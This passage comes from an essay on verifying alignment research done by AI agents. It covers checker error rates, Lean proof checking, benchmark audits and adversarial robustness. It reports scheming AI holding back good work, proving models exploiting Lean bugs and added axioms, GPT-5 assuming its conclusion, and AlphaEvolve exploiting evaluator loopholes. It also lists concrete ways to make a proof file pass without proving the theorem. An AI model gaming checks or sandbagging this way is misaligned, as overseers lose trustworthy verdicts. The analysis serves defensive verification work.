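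The next step is to use automated experiments to improve the checking of conceptual work. He suggests several.

- Researchers write philosophical arguments with subtle mistakes, find people who miss them, and measure whether AI assistance helps those people to spot them.
- They keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields can use the model to reproduce them.
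- They train a model on easy problems and test it on harder ones that people can still grade. This gives some evidence about how it will behave on problems too hard for anyone to grade.

Such experiments would measure a checker's error rate and help to lower it before anyone relied on the checker. But they need questions with known answers, and a laboratory would have to assume that the results carry over to questions nobody can yet answer. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that people can supervise the fuzzy judgements involved.

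A commenter on Carlsmith's essay argues that experimental science depends on conceptual judgement too. Some sources give about 1 millisecond as the time brain cells take to reabsorb certain neurotransmitters, and others give about 10. Repeating the experiments would only confirm both figures. The commenter thinks that the researchers behind the lower figure measured how quickly the chemical drifts out of the space between cells and mistook this for reabsorption. Carlsmith replies that experiments could probably test this explanation once somebody had proposed it. The commenter answers that people can usually verify a gap in a paper when an AI points it out, but they can't verify an AI's claim that nothing is missing. This seems right, and it limits any gate, because a gate can only check what somebody submits.

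The plan becomes much riskier if the AI is scheming, meaning that it secretly works against its developers to gain power. Carlsmith notes that peer review in physics and biology has not had to withstand much deliberate sabotage. A scheming AI could also hold back its good work, which would lower *p*. If *p* fell from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent at a false-acceptance rate of 0.1 per cent, the share of accepted work that is bad would rise from 9 to 50 per cent, even if the AI's fakes got no better. Carlsmith is more hopeful about getting safe experimental or formal work from such an AI, because people can check it better than conceptual work, but he considers any such attempt very dangerous.

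### Is good alignment work easier to recognise than to produce?

Carlsmith took his target from Leike's *A minimal viable product for alignment* (2022), which proposed building an AI aligned well enough to speed up alignment research, rather than solving the whole problem first. OpenAI's Superalignment team, which Leike discussed on AXRP, later gave itself four years to solve alignment this way. The proposal relies on the claim that "evaluation is often easier than generation". Leike finds it much easier to tell whether an alignment idea is promising than to think of one, and he asks what the best of 100 or 1,000,000 ideas from a future language model would look like. He adds that if people can't recognise a good proposal even with AI help, they will also struggle to adopt good proposals from humans.

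In the comments under the post, the alignment researcher John Wentworth objected that choosing the ideas that look best to a reviewer also favours ideas that fool the reviewer. Another commenter illustrated this with made-up numbers. Suppose 2²⁰⁰ possible texts would look like promising alignment proposals, and 2¹⁰⁰ of them are correct. A random pick from these texts would then be correct about once in 10³⁰ tries.

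Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, replied to Wentworth that such a counting argument would imply that nearly all persuasive proposals by humans are wrong too. He accepted that fooling someone is easier than doing good work when the review is short, but he expected good work to become the easier way to pass when the review is long and the critics are well informed. Wentworth answered that human authors can inspect their own reasoning as well as the finished proposal, and that an AI's reasoning may be too unlike ours for this to help.

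Christiano is right that the count is weak evidence about *p*, because real authors don't draw at random from everything that sounds convincing. But rewarding an AI for a reviewer's approval moves it towards whatever sounds convincing, which was Wentworth's original concern. Experiments would have to show how far. The two agreed that they differ over Wentworth's view that evaluation is no easier than generation until the evaluator is close to perfect, which Christiano called obviously wrong. The table suggests that each could be right for different problems, since an agent that often succeeds needs only a mediocre checker, while one that almost never succeeds needs a nearly perfect one.

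Leike was more moderate in the comments than his proposal might suggest. He thought people would probably accept a bad proposal at some point, and he put his hopes in reviewers with AI assistance. He also said that false acceptances matter far more than false rejections, which computing power can make up for. Another commenter pointed out a weakness in his argument about human proposals. Human proposals may contain honest mistakes, but nobody is likely to have selected them for looking right while being wrong. Reviewers who are good enough to judge them may therefore not be good enough to judge an AI's proposals.

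### What makes checking easy in mathematics

Christiano's best examples of easy recognition came from mathematics, physics and computer science. Wentworth replied that those fields have precise formulations of what they study and alignment does not. A mathematician can check a proof about prime numbers because "prime" has an exact definition, but nobody has an equally good definition of "deceptive". Christiano answered that people can recognise a good definition more easily than invent one.

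A third commenter raised cryptography, which has exact definitions but still has trouble with evaluation. Christiano replied that recognising a good cipher, or an attack on one, is easier than coming up with it. The commenter cited AES, a widely used cipher, and guessed that designing it took perhaps a tenth of the effort that went into learning which attacks a cipher must resist. Nobody has yet proved AES secure. Christiano is right about attacks, but a cipher is secure only if no practical attack exists, and people can't confirm that by examining attacks one at a time. The same difficulty applies to a claim that an AI system is safe.

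Leike makes a narrower claim in a later talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*. He accepts that the rule has exceptions, since encrypting a message is much easier than breaking the encryption, but maintains that it holds for academic research, including alignment research.

Wentworth returned to the dispute in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), where he suggests that Christiano thinks checking is generally "easy". Wentworth expects most of the goods in his house to be bad in ways he hasn't noticed, such as a desk and screen that leave his neck sore hours later. Several commenters disputed his account of Christiano's view. One pointed out that checking whether a chair is comfortable is still easier than making a chair. Wentworth replied that a product's easily checked properties seldom include everything that matters to the buyer. He argued that a single property that is both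 necessary for survival and hard to verify would be enough to prevent people from delegating alignment work to AI.

A gate needs a false-acceptance rate well below the share of submitted work that is good, so it isn't enough for work to be easier to check than to produce. For mathematical proofs, a small program can come close to meeting that requirement. One commenter on Wentworth's post wondered whether people could require an AI to prove that its alignment research is valid. Another comment illustrates the difficulty with the example of a proof that a certain fridge is the best one for its buyer. The buyer could follow every step and still not know whether the proof made the right assumptions about what he wants.

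## Do machine-checked proofs resist gaming?

Of the three gates, a machine-checked proof comes closest to a sound check. The proof kernel has had bugs, including two that became known in July 2026. But most problems so far arose because the formal statement meant something its author did not intend, or because the software around the kernel reported a success that the kernel had never confirmed.

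### From an informal claim to a verdict

Lean is a programming language that people also use to write mathematics. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut, 2026) shows language models how Lean works with a small argument in which the cat is blue, anyone blue is nice, and so the cat is nice. The argument takes four steps in Lean.

1. Formalization. The author declares that there are objects, that one of them is Cat, and that Blue and Nice are properties an object can have. The premises become axioms, which Lean accepts without proof. Axiom T1 states that Cat is blue, and axiom R1 states that every blue object is nice. The theorem to prove is "Nice Cat".
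2. Proof. The author writes "R1 Cat T1", which means "apply rule R1 to Cat, using fact T1". For longer proofs, authors mostly write tactics, which are short commands that run programs to build the steps.
3. Elaboration. Lean translates the author's text into a fully explicit expression in its core language and fills in the details the author left out.
4. Kernel check. The kernel works out what the expression establishes. R1 applied to Cat gives "if Cat is blue, then Cat is nice", and T1 supplies the condition. The result matches the theorem, so the kernel accepts the proof.

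According to *Type Checking in Lean 4*, Lean's kernel contains only the minimum machinery for building and checking expressions. Tactics can be long and full of mistakes without undermining verification, because the kernel checks the finished expression they produce.

An accepted proof shows that the formal statement follows from the definitions and axioms in the file and the libraries it imports. "Nice" is only a label, so if the English premise had said "hungry" and the author had typed "Nice" by mistake, the kernel would have accepted the same proof. It would also accept the theorem if the author declared "Nice Cat" as an axiom and cited it. A reader can catch that trick with the Lean command that lists every axiom a theorem depends on, since ordinary mathematics needs only three standard ones. No command can reveal the mistake about "hungry", because the English sentence is not in the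 file.

### A correct proof of the wrong statement

Subtraction is a common source of mistakes. Lean's natural numbers start at 0, so 2 − 3 equals 0. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) gives an example from FormalMath, a benchmark of 5,560 problems. The exercise asks how the set M of all numbers a² + 1 is related to the set N of all numbers b² − 4b + 5, where a and b are positive whole numbers.

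| b | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| b² − 4b + 5 in ordinary arithmetic | 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 17 |
| b² − 4b + 5 with Lean's natural numbers | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 17 |

M consists of 2, 5, 10, 17 and so on. In ordinary arithmetic, N contains all of these and also 1, so the right answer is that M is a proper subset of N. With Lean's natural numbers, N no longer contains 1 or 2, so it is a proper subset of M. The formal version of the correct answer is therefore false, and an agent could prove the reverse. The kernel would correctly accept the proof, although a student who gave that answer would fail the exercise.

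Contradictory hypotheses, by contrast, make a theorem far too easy to prove. An early version of CombiBench, a benchmark of 100 combinatorics problems, included a problem about an endless repeating string of letters. The problem specifies the string's shortest period, the smallest number of places it can be shifted and stay the same. The formal version required that no smaller number be a period. But zero is smaller, and shifting any string by zero places leaves it unchanged. No string could meet the requirement, so the hypotheses contradicted each other.

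A model proved the theorem in about ten lines by deriving a contradiction from its assumptions, without doing any combinatorics. In standard logic anything follows from a contradiction, so the theorem was vacuously true. Lean worked correctly throughout. The benchmark's maintainers have since corrected the statement, and requiring the smaller number to be at least 1 is enough to fix it.

### How common are faulty statements?

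Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automated checkers over five benchmarks that researchers use to compare theorem-proving models. Several have more than one release, so the audit covered 13 variants with about 10,000 problems in total. A checker looks for a risky pattern, such as subtraction of natural numbers, and tries to prove that it is harmless, for example because another condition guarantees that the first number is larger. It reports a finding only if that attempt fails.

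The audit produced 4,833 findings. It certified 398 of them mechanically, for example with a counterexample to the theorem or a proof that its hypotheses conflict.

Neither figure is an error rate. Some variants are copies or corrected versions of others, so the same fault can be counted several times, and one problem can trigger several checkers. Many findings are also false alarms. The team labelled 55 warnings from one benchmark, ProverBench, by hand and found that 42 identified real problems. ProverBench also accounts for 208 of the 398 certified issues, seemingly mostly because its files assume facts as axioms, which the checkers flagged 199 times. The other twelve variants have 190 certified issues among almost 10,000 statements, about one in every 50.

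The true share of faulty statements could still be higher, because these checkers can't compare a formal statement with the English original. One CombiBench problem asks for a proof that pairs of points chosen from 997 points in a plane have at least 1,991 different midpoints. The first formal version did not require the points to be distinct, so it was false, because there is only one midpoint if all the points coincide.

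Ammanamanchi and colleagues also used language models to look for such mismatches in 92 selected problems. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, with extended reasoning, found 91 per cent of the known errors, but only 24 per cent of the errors it reported were real. A model like this can narrow down what people need to read, but it can't determine on its own which statements are faithful.

People also make mistakes about faithfulness. The audit's main example of a missing hypothesis is a textbook exercise on linear maps, whose formal version omits the condition that the space has finite dimension. The theorem is true without this condition, although Ammanamanchi and colleagues write that it is needed. The proof needs only a complement to a certain subspace, and every subspace of a vector space has one given the axiom of choice, which is one of Lean's three standard axioms. The omission is harmless and makes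 the formal statement more general than the textbook's.

Faulty statements can distort scores in both directions. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 statements that were impossible to prove. Two proving models had solved none of the originals, which is reassuring about the kernel, but one solved 3 of the corrected versions and the other solved 2. Statements that omit part of the problem raise scores instead, because they are easier to prove than the full problem. For a laboratory using proofs as a gate, an impossible statement wastes computing time, but one that is too weak can create false confidence.

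### When the theorem never reaches the kernel

Lean's `apply?` tactic searches the library for a result that fits the current step of a proof. If it finds nothing suitable, Lean fills the gap with a placeholder and should warn the user that the proof is incomplete. In versions before 4.20.0, another error in the same proof could make Lean stop before it issued the warning or sent the theorem to the kernel, and Lean then reported no errors.

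At least three proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a proving model trained by reinforcement learning, relied on this bug. One was for a problem in miniF2F, a benchmark of olympiad-level problems, and two were for problems from the Putnam, an American university competition. In one of the Putnam proofs, the placeholder stood in for the inequality the problem asked for. Lean's developers have since fixed the bug.

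Ammanamanchi and colleagues conclude that "RL-trained provers will find and exploit any verification loophole that increases reward". Three proofs are weak evidence for such a broad claim, and they don't establish whether training made the trick more common. But they show that a prover can pass a check without proving the theorem, and that its developers can then report the result as a success.

*Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) describes another proof by the smaller version of the same model. Lean's usual placeholder for a missing proof is the word "sorry". The server that ran the proof scanned its text for that word and found nothing, but the placeholder appeared when the researchers listed the theorem's axioms.

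*LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026), a report on another proving model, lists several cruder ways to make a file compile without proving the theorem. A prover can replace the theorem with a trivial one of the same name, make Lean stop processing the file before it reaches the theorem, or add an absurd axiom from which everything follows. Verus, a tool for verifying software, has similar weak points. Like most such tools, it lets programmers assume facts about hardware or outside code. *TLA-Verus* (2026) points out that an agent can use this feature inside a proof to assume what it was meant to show, and Verus will report no errors.

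The program that looks for these tricks can have faults too. *Proof-Carrying Evolution* (2026) originally checked which axioms its proofs used by reading the log that Lean prints. A proof can forge that log by printing its own text, and reviewers got the check to accept a proof of a false statement. The system now gets the list of axioms directly from Lean, and a routine test confirms that the checker rejects a fake axiom.

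### Stricter checking

In May 2025, after the DeepSeek case, Rute (2025) proposed on a Lean discussion forum that a separate tool compare each proof with a trusted copy of the statement. Lean now has such a tool, comparator. *Validating a Lean Proof*, in the Lean Language Reference, explains when to use it. It distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which may be designed to mislead, and puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious group. It then describes a series of increasingly strict checks.

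- Check marks in the editor show that the kernel has accepted the current theorem. They appear even if an earlier result that the theorem relies on is incomplete.
- Listing the axioms reveals incomplete results and invented assumptions anywhere in the chain.
- Replaying the stored proofs through the kernel catches programs that slipped a theorem into Lean's records without a check.
- Comparator starts from a statement that a person has written in a trusted file. It builds the submitted proof in a sandbox, which is an isolated environment that keeps hostile code away from the rest of the computer. Outside the sandbox, it confirms that the proof is of the trusted statement and replays it through Lean's kernel, an independent checker such as nanoda, or both.

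The manual recommends comparator for high-risk uses and gives "unaligned AI" as an example. Even then, users have to assume that Lean's logic is consistent, that the sandbox is secure, that no bug affects every checker, and that the trusted file states the right theorem. Comparator would stop a prover from swapping in an easier theorem, but it would not catch a faulty official statement, as in the CombiBench problem.

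### Bugs in the kernel

In December 2025 Rute wrote that AI systems had so far rarely exploited quirks in Lean to make a bad proof look good, though he thought it could become more common. By the following summer, people were finding serious flaws, sometimes with help from AI.

According to the *Lean 4.32.1* release notes (Lean Language Reference, 2026), Patrick Hulin found a kernel bug with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A malicious program running alongside the kernel could use the bug to get any theorem accepted, including a false one. The developers released a fix on 22 July 2026 and noted that the bug did not affect comparator.

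Six days later they fixed a worse bug, which Ramana Kumar had discovered. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), an attacker could exploit it even when the user ran comparator. Kumar demonstrated the bug with a bogus proof that the Collatz conjecture is false. The conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Nobody has proved or refuted it in almost a century. Both Lean and nanoda accepted Kumar's proof, as Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* describes.

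The proof used one flaw in Lean's kernel and a different one in a week-old version of nanoda. A second checker with different flaws protects well against honest errors, but an attacker who knows a flaw in each can build a single proof that exploits both.

*Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug 14576* describes the fault as a mistake in the program, not a flaw in Lean's theory. An author could trigger it only by sending definitions straight to the kernel, because the usual route through Lean catches the error. The developers pushed a fix an hour after receiving the report. Once a kernel is fixed, people can recheck old proofs with the new version to find any that should have failed. Recovering from an overused test set is harder, because somebody has to collect new data.

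A third flaw, made public in September, was outside the kernel. While testing a new code-review method with GPT-5.6, the security company Trail of Bits found an error in a Lean function that cuts up text. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows Lean's editor displaying check marks beside a nonsensical proof of the theorem. The flaw affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1.

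People found these three flaws by looking for them, and reported them. None of the cases involved a research agent cheating during its work. But they show that the kernel's false-acceptance rate is above zero when someone searches hard for flaws, and that AI models can now help with the search.

### Do models mistranslate to get a proof?

An agent that writes both the statement and the proof can cheat more easily, by choosing a statement it can prove. Kim and colleagues tested whether GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 did this on 303 logic puzzles. Each puzzle gives premises in English and asks whether a conclusion follows. The model translated the premises into Lean, then proved the conclusion, proved its opposite, or reported that it could do neither. When it gave a definite answer, it was right 94 to 98 per cent of the time.

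Kim and colleagues then pressured the models by telling them which answer to prove. They ran every puzzle once for "true" and once for "false". If the premises are consistent, a faithful translation can support at most one of these. In a harsher version, they also hinted that a literal translation might not be enough. The models usually reported failure when they could not find a proof. In the larger of the two puzzle sets, both runs succeeded on 7 to 11 of the 203 puzzles. At most 4 of these remained after Kim and colleagues removed faulty puzzles.

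Kim and colleagues also had another model, Claude Opus 4.5, classify 124 wrong answers. It classified 95 as coming from faithful translations. It attributed 17 of the 49 errors with the hint to unfaithful translations, compared with 12 of the 75 without it, so the hint may have had some effect. Kim and colleagues conclude that there was no systematic gaming when one model did the whole job.

Results got worse when the two steps were separated, even though separation looks like an obvious safeguard. The model first wrote the formal statement, then received it in a second stage with instructions to prove it without changing it. Accuracy on definite answers fell to between 70 and 91 per cent. GPT-5 added an axiom during the second stage in 107 of 909 runs. In 59 of the 105 cases that Kim and colleagues analysed, the new axiom was the conclusion itself. GPT-5 tended to do this after earlier proof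 attempts had failed.

DeepSeek-R1 almost never changed the statement in the second stage, and its mistakes came in the translation. In one puzzle, one premise is that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the conclusion is that it won the most at the last summer Olympics. The proof needs an extra rule linking the place to the event. GPT-5 translated the premise correctly, could not reach the conclusion, and added the conclusion as an axiom, although it then reported its answer as uncertain. DeepSeek-R1 made the translated premise identical to the conclusion, so the proof was trivial. It had written in its reasoning that this would happen.

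GPT-5's added axioms are easier to deal with than DeepSeek-R1's mistranslation. Only an instruction protected the formal statement from changes, but a program can compare the two stages, find every added axiom and reject the file. The mistranslation can be checked only against the English sentence, and the judging model missed the error.

The good result from the one-step version also has limits. The judge missed at least one mistranslation there too, in which "a design by Max" became a design that Max adores. More importantly, the experimenters did not train either model to get proofs accepted, and they allowed only a few attempts per puzzle. An agent trained on the kernel's verdict, or left to search for days, could behave differently from the two 2025 models in the study.

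Translating a claim into a formal statement can be a bottleneck even when nobody is cheating. *FormalTCS* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 143 theorems from recent papers in theoretical computer science. When experts supplied the formal statement, the best model proved 28.7 per cent of the theorems within eight tries. When models had to write the formal statement themselves from a precise English version, the best score was 11.2 per cent. The second test is strict, because a program must prove the model's statement equivalent to the experts' version and may fail to do so for some correct statements. Even so, the gap suggests that a laboratory could end up with an agent that is better at proving statements than at writing them correctly.

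### When the checker computes instead of proving

Much automated mathematics relies on a program that tests each answer numerically. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, uses a language model to write and rewrite programs and keeps those that score well on a user-supplied evaluator. In *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) tried it on 67 problems. AlphaEvolve matched the best known answer on most of them and improved on it for several. They also saw a "cheating phenomenon", in which the system exploited loopholes in the evaluator instead of solving the problem.

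One kind of loophole came from checking a condition at only some points. Suppose a function must be positive everywhere between 0 and 1, and the evaluator tests it at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. The function cos(20π*x*) equals 1 at every one of those points and −1 halfway between them, so it passes the test but violates the condition. A person would be unlikely to propose such a function by accident, but a search that rewards high scores can find one.

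Bérczi (2026) encountered a different loophole in *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic*. He was studying a step-by-step procedure for removing singularities, which are points where a geometric shape is not smooth. He wanted AlphaEvolve to find a formula that ranks how bad a singularity is, so that a falling rank would show the procedure was making progress. In the first few runs, the formulas exploited signals that simply change with time, such as a count of certain objects the procedure had created. He then limited the formulas to a fixed list of measurements and required the same measurements to always give the same rank.

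A later formula passed all 71 of Bérczi's test cases, but he then found a counterexample to a conjecture he had based on it. He enlarged the test set to 100 hard cases, including the counterexamples he had found, and AlphaEvolve produced a new formula that passed them all. He presents the general claims as conjectures.

Stricter arithmetic closes some of these gaps. Computers usually store numbers to limited precision, so a program can accept a condition that fails by a tiny amount. *Proof-Carrying Evolution* reports a case where ordinary computer arithmetic produced a bound of 10,000 steps, but exact arithmetic required 10,001. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) avoids the problem by converting the final answer to exact fractions and replacing any logarithm with a fraction rounded in the direction that keeps the result valid.

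A full proof offers the strongest protection when somebody can produce one. For one problem in three dimensions, AlphaEvolve found a construction, a second AI system, Deep Think, proved that it worked, and a third, AlphaProof, translated the proof into Lean. In four dimensions the proof was too difficult for AlphaProof, and Georgiev and colleagues checked it by hand, which is a weaker check than Lean provides.

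### The record of verified software

Programmers have used machine-checked proofs for years to show that software meets its specification. In 2011 Yang and colleagues tested C compilers, which translate C code into instructions for a computer, on randomly generated programs. They found no errors in the verified parts of one compiler, CompCert. In 2017 Fonseca and colleagues studied distributed systems, which run across several computers, and found bugs where verified code met unverified code.

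A recent Lean program for handling zip files fits the same pattern. *Who watches the watchers* describes two bugs that affected it, both outside the code that the author had proved correct. At least one was found with a fuzzer, a tool that feeds a program large numbers of malformed files. One bug was in Lean's runtime, which every compiled Lean program needs in order to run, and it allowed a small, specially made file to corrupt the computer's memory. The proofs assumed that the runtime was correct. The other bug could make the program fail because it used a file size written in the archive without checking it, and no theorem covered that part of the program.

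Writing the specification is often hard as well. Ammanamanchi and colleagues cite seL4, the verified core of an operating system, whose developers had to revise its formal specification many times before it described the behaviour they wanted.

### Which steps a proof protects

Suppose an AAR proves that a chatbot never sends a message unless a filter has approved it. If the laboratory uses comparator and an up-to-date kernel, it has very good reason to believe that the formal statement follows from its assumptions, even if it distrusts the agent. A long search could still find a bug in the checker, so the laboratory should watch for proofs that use odd features of Lean and rerun old proofs whenever the kernel changes.

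The specification has no such protection. "Approved" might include messages the filter never finished reading, just as "period" included zero in the CombiBench problem. If the agent wrote the definition, somebody else has to compare it with what the laboratory meant. The proof also can't show that filtering was the right problem to work on, or that the laboratory wanted a filtered chatbot. It is also unclear whether anyone can state a goal such as honesty formally.

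Machine checking partly protects the conclusion a laboratory draws from a theorem. Lean can check that a result follows from that theorem and others, which removes one source of error from a long safety argument. But the laboratory wants a conclusion about a running system, and the theorem describes that system only if the runtime, the hardware and the unverified code behave as the proof assumes.

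## Do adversarial verifiers resist gaming better than fixed tests?

A fixed test set contains the same questions however hard somebody works to pass it. An adversarial verifier can look for weak points in the finished output and change tactics if the first attempt fails. If it is rewarded for finding faults, it has a reason to try new lines of attack as authors get better at avoiding old ones, so its effort can grow with theirs.

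One serious fault is enough for an adversarial verifier to reject an output, but a pass is weaker evidence because the verifier may have searched poorly. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) calls robustness a "negative goal", because a defender has to show that no attack can succeed. The value of a pass therefore depends on the verifier's false-acceptance rate, which is hard to measure because nobody has a list of the flaws it missed.

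### Scores and attackers in image recognition

The closest precedent is the effort to protect image classifiers from adversarial examples. In 2013 Szegedy and colleagues found that tiny changes to a picture, often invisible to people, could make a neural network mislabel it. In a well-known example, a classifier that had recognised a panda labelled the altered picture a gibbon. Researchers responded with many defences. They usually tested each one by letting an attack program change every picture by a small permitted amount, then reporting how many pictures the classifier still labelled correctly.

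A classifier's robustness score depends on the attack used to measure it. Most attacks calculate which small pixel changes would increase the classifier's error, then make them. A defence can scramble the information used in that calculation without making the classifier any more reliable. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) looked for this effect in nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. They were all the defences accepted there whose papers claimed resistance to an attacker with full knowledge of the classifier but offered no proof. Seven relied on the effect. Attacks designed to get around it defeated six of the seven completely and one partially, within the limits each paper had set for attackers.

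Some of the drops were large. Athalye and colleagues cut one defence's accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 from a reported 46 per cent to 9 per cent. The two defences that did not rely on scrambling used adversarial training, which adds attacked pictures to the training data. The better one kept 47 per cent accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, where an ordinary classifier gets about 95 per cent on unaltered pictures.

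Researchers then began testing defences with adaptive attacks, which are designed for the particular defence being tested. According to *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020), almost no defences had faced such attacks in 2017, but a third had in 2018 and nearly all had by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues chose 13 recent defences from leading conferences and got past every one, though almost all the defences had already been through adaptive tests. They picked the 13 to illustrate different ideas, so the result doesn't measure the failure rate for the whole field. But they reported every defence they had selected, and the developers of 12 acknowledged that the attacks worked.

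The new attacks needed no new technical tools and were simpler than the ones the defenders had tried. Defenders had often reused an attack that had beaten some earlier defence, without adapting it to their own, which turned the attack into a fixed test. They were also attacking their own work, and a successful attack could have kept them from publishing, whereas the outsiders who found the faults could publish a paper about them.

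In 2018, Athalye and colleagues described five patterns that suggest a defence is scrambling the attacker's information, and cautioned that the list might not cover every case. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) reported that researchers had begun to treat the absence of all five as proof of a sound defence. But some defences scramble the information without showing any of these patterns.

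In *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) blame much of the slow progress in adversarial robustness on researchers who pursued better benchmark numbers without testing rigorously. They add that later evaluators often exposed weak defences using standard attacks that already existed when the defences were published. Goodhart drift therefore occurred even in a field that studies adversaries. Adversarial verifiers exposed weak defences much better than benchmark scores did, but only when they were independent of the defence's author and examined the specific defence.

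If an author repairs a defence after an attack, that attack is no longer a fair test of the defence. Athalye and colleagues therefore compare a final adaptive attack, made once the design is complete, to evaluating a model on test data. A laboratory that lets an AAR consult the same attacker after every draft is using that attacker as a validation set, and needs a different attacker for the final check.

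### What a robustness certificate guarantees

Some researchers tried to end the contest between attackers and defenders with proofs. These proofs, called certificates, guarantee that no change below a stated size can alter the classifier's label for a particular picture, even if the change comes from an attack that nobody has invented yet.

*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) shows how to obtain a robustness guarantee for any classifier. The method adds random noise to many copies of a picture, has the classifier label each copy, and takes the most common label as the answer. If an attacker changes the original picture slightly, the distribution of noisy copies still overlaps heavily with the old one, so the vote cannot change much.

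For a classifier with two labels, suppose that the winning label gets a share *p* of the votes and that the noise has standard deviation σ. After an attacker makes a change of size *d*, the winning label still gets at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) − *d*/σ)

of the votes. Here Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable falls below *z*, and Φ⁻¹ reverses it. The label cannot change while this share exceeds one half, which gives a guaranteed radius of

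*R* = σΦ⁻¹(*p*)

For example, let σ be 0.25 and *p* be 97.7 per cent, so that Φ⁻¹(*p*) is about 2. A change of size 0.25 leaves the winner with at least 84 per cent of the votes. At size 0.5 the guaranteed share falls to 50 per cent, so the winner is no longer guaranteed. Cohen and colleagues also prove that nobody can certify a larger radius from the vote shares alone.

The size of a change to an image is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to its pixel values, which run from 0 to 1. A change of size 1 could move one value from 0 to 1, or move 1,000 values by about 0.03 each. The paper's ImageNet results show the downside of the guarantee.

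| Guaranteed radius | Correct and certified | Correct on unaltered pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

The middle column counts only pictures that the classifier labels correctly, because a certificate shows that a label is stable and a wrong label can be stable too. The vote shares are estimated from a finite number of noisy copies, so a certificate can be wrong, with a small probability that the user can set in advance.

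Attacks give an upper bound on how many inputs a classifier would label correctly against a perfect attacker, and certificates give a lower bound. Suppose a certificate proves that a classifier will label 49 of 100 pictures correctly under any allowed attack, and the best known attack leaves 60 correct. A perfect attacker would then leave between 49 and 60 correct. A better attack can lower the upper bound, and a better proof can raise the lower one. The defences that Athalye and colleagues broke were published with only an upper bound. Schwinn and colleagues note that the gap between the two bounds has stayed large, and that the size of language models makes it harder to close.

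### Was small distance the right requirement?

Like a Lean proof, a certificate guarantees only what its specification states. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) argued that most defence papers used a specification that fitted no real security problem. More than fifty papers assumed that the attacker receives a random picture and may change it only within a small distance of the original. Gilmer and colleagues could not find a compelling example of a real product or service where an attacker would have to make changes nobody could notice.

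An attacker who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign could cover the sign or knock it over, which is easier and more reliable than altering it subtly, a popular example of an attack. Signs also blow down in the wind, so a safe car has to cope with missing signs anyway. Spammers who send images make the whole image themselves, so they have no original picture to stay close to.

The distance was also a poor measure of what people notice. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel is barely visible but usually counts as a large change, and two altered pictures at the same distance from the original can look very different. Gilmer and colleagues doubted that a stop-sign detector would be worth having if it resisted tiny changes but performed worse on ordinary signs.

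Defenders of the small-distance rule called it a tractable first step. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), an overview of the field, recommends it as a convenient way to formalise the contest for basic research. In *Is Certifying ℓₚ Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) go further, arguing that a model must at least meet it to be used where security matters. They say that certificates can end the cycle of new attacks defeating new defences, but concede that few practitioners use them and that companies deploy vulnerable models anyway.

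These positions are compatible. A classifier that fails under tiny changes will also fail against an attacker who is allowed to make larger ones, so resisting tiny changes is necessary for broad robustness. Gilmer and colleagues object that meeting this requirement may do little for security if attackers have easier options. It is most valuable as a first step toward broader robustness, but progress on both has been slow.

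Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, write that even the problem of defending against small changes to an input remains largely unsolved after a decade. Research has meanwhile moved to language models, where they consider the problems harder to define, solve and evaluate. An image classifier's mistake is easy to recognise, but "harmful" text has no formal definition. Attackers can also type anything they like. People still find worse failures than automated attacks do.

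Some researchers reply that newer models are harder to attack. Rando and colleagues accept that this may be true on average but see little improvement in the worst case. The results of *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), which tested 12 recent defences for language models, support their view. Attacks had almost never succeeded in the original evaluations of most of these defences, but attacks tuned to each defence succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of them.

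Rando et al. and Schwinn et al. both recommend more work on narrow, well-defined problems. The small-distance rule defined one such problem precisely enough for outsiders to prove that a defence had failed. With a vaguer requirement, a defender can dispute whether an attack counts. Schwinn et al. also want standard benchmarks and community leaderboards. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) describes one such project, AttackBench, which ranks attack programs on a public leaderboard so that defenders can pick strong ones. This should expose weak tests, but Tramèr et al. found that no single attack would have beaten all 13 defences they studied, so the top-ranked program can't replace a person who studies the particular defence.

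### AI debate

There are too few expert attackers to test the hundreds of findings that AARs can produce in a day. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed using a second AI as the adversary. Two AI systems give competing answers to a question and take turns making short statements. A human judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. Developers train both systems to win, which gives each an incentive to expose the other's errors.

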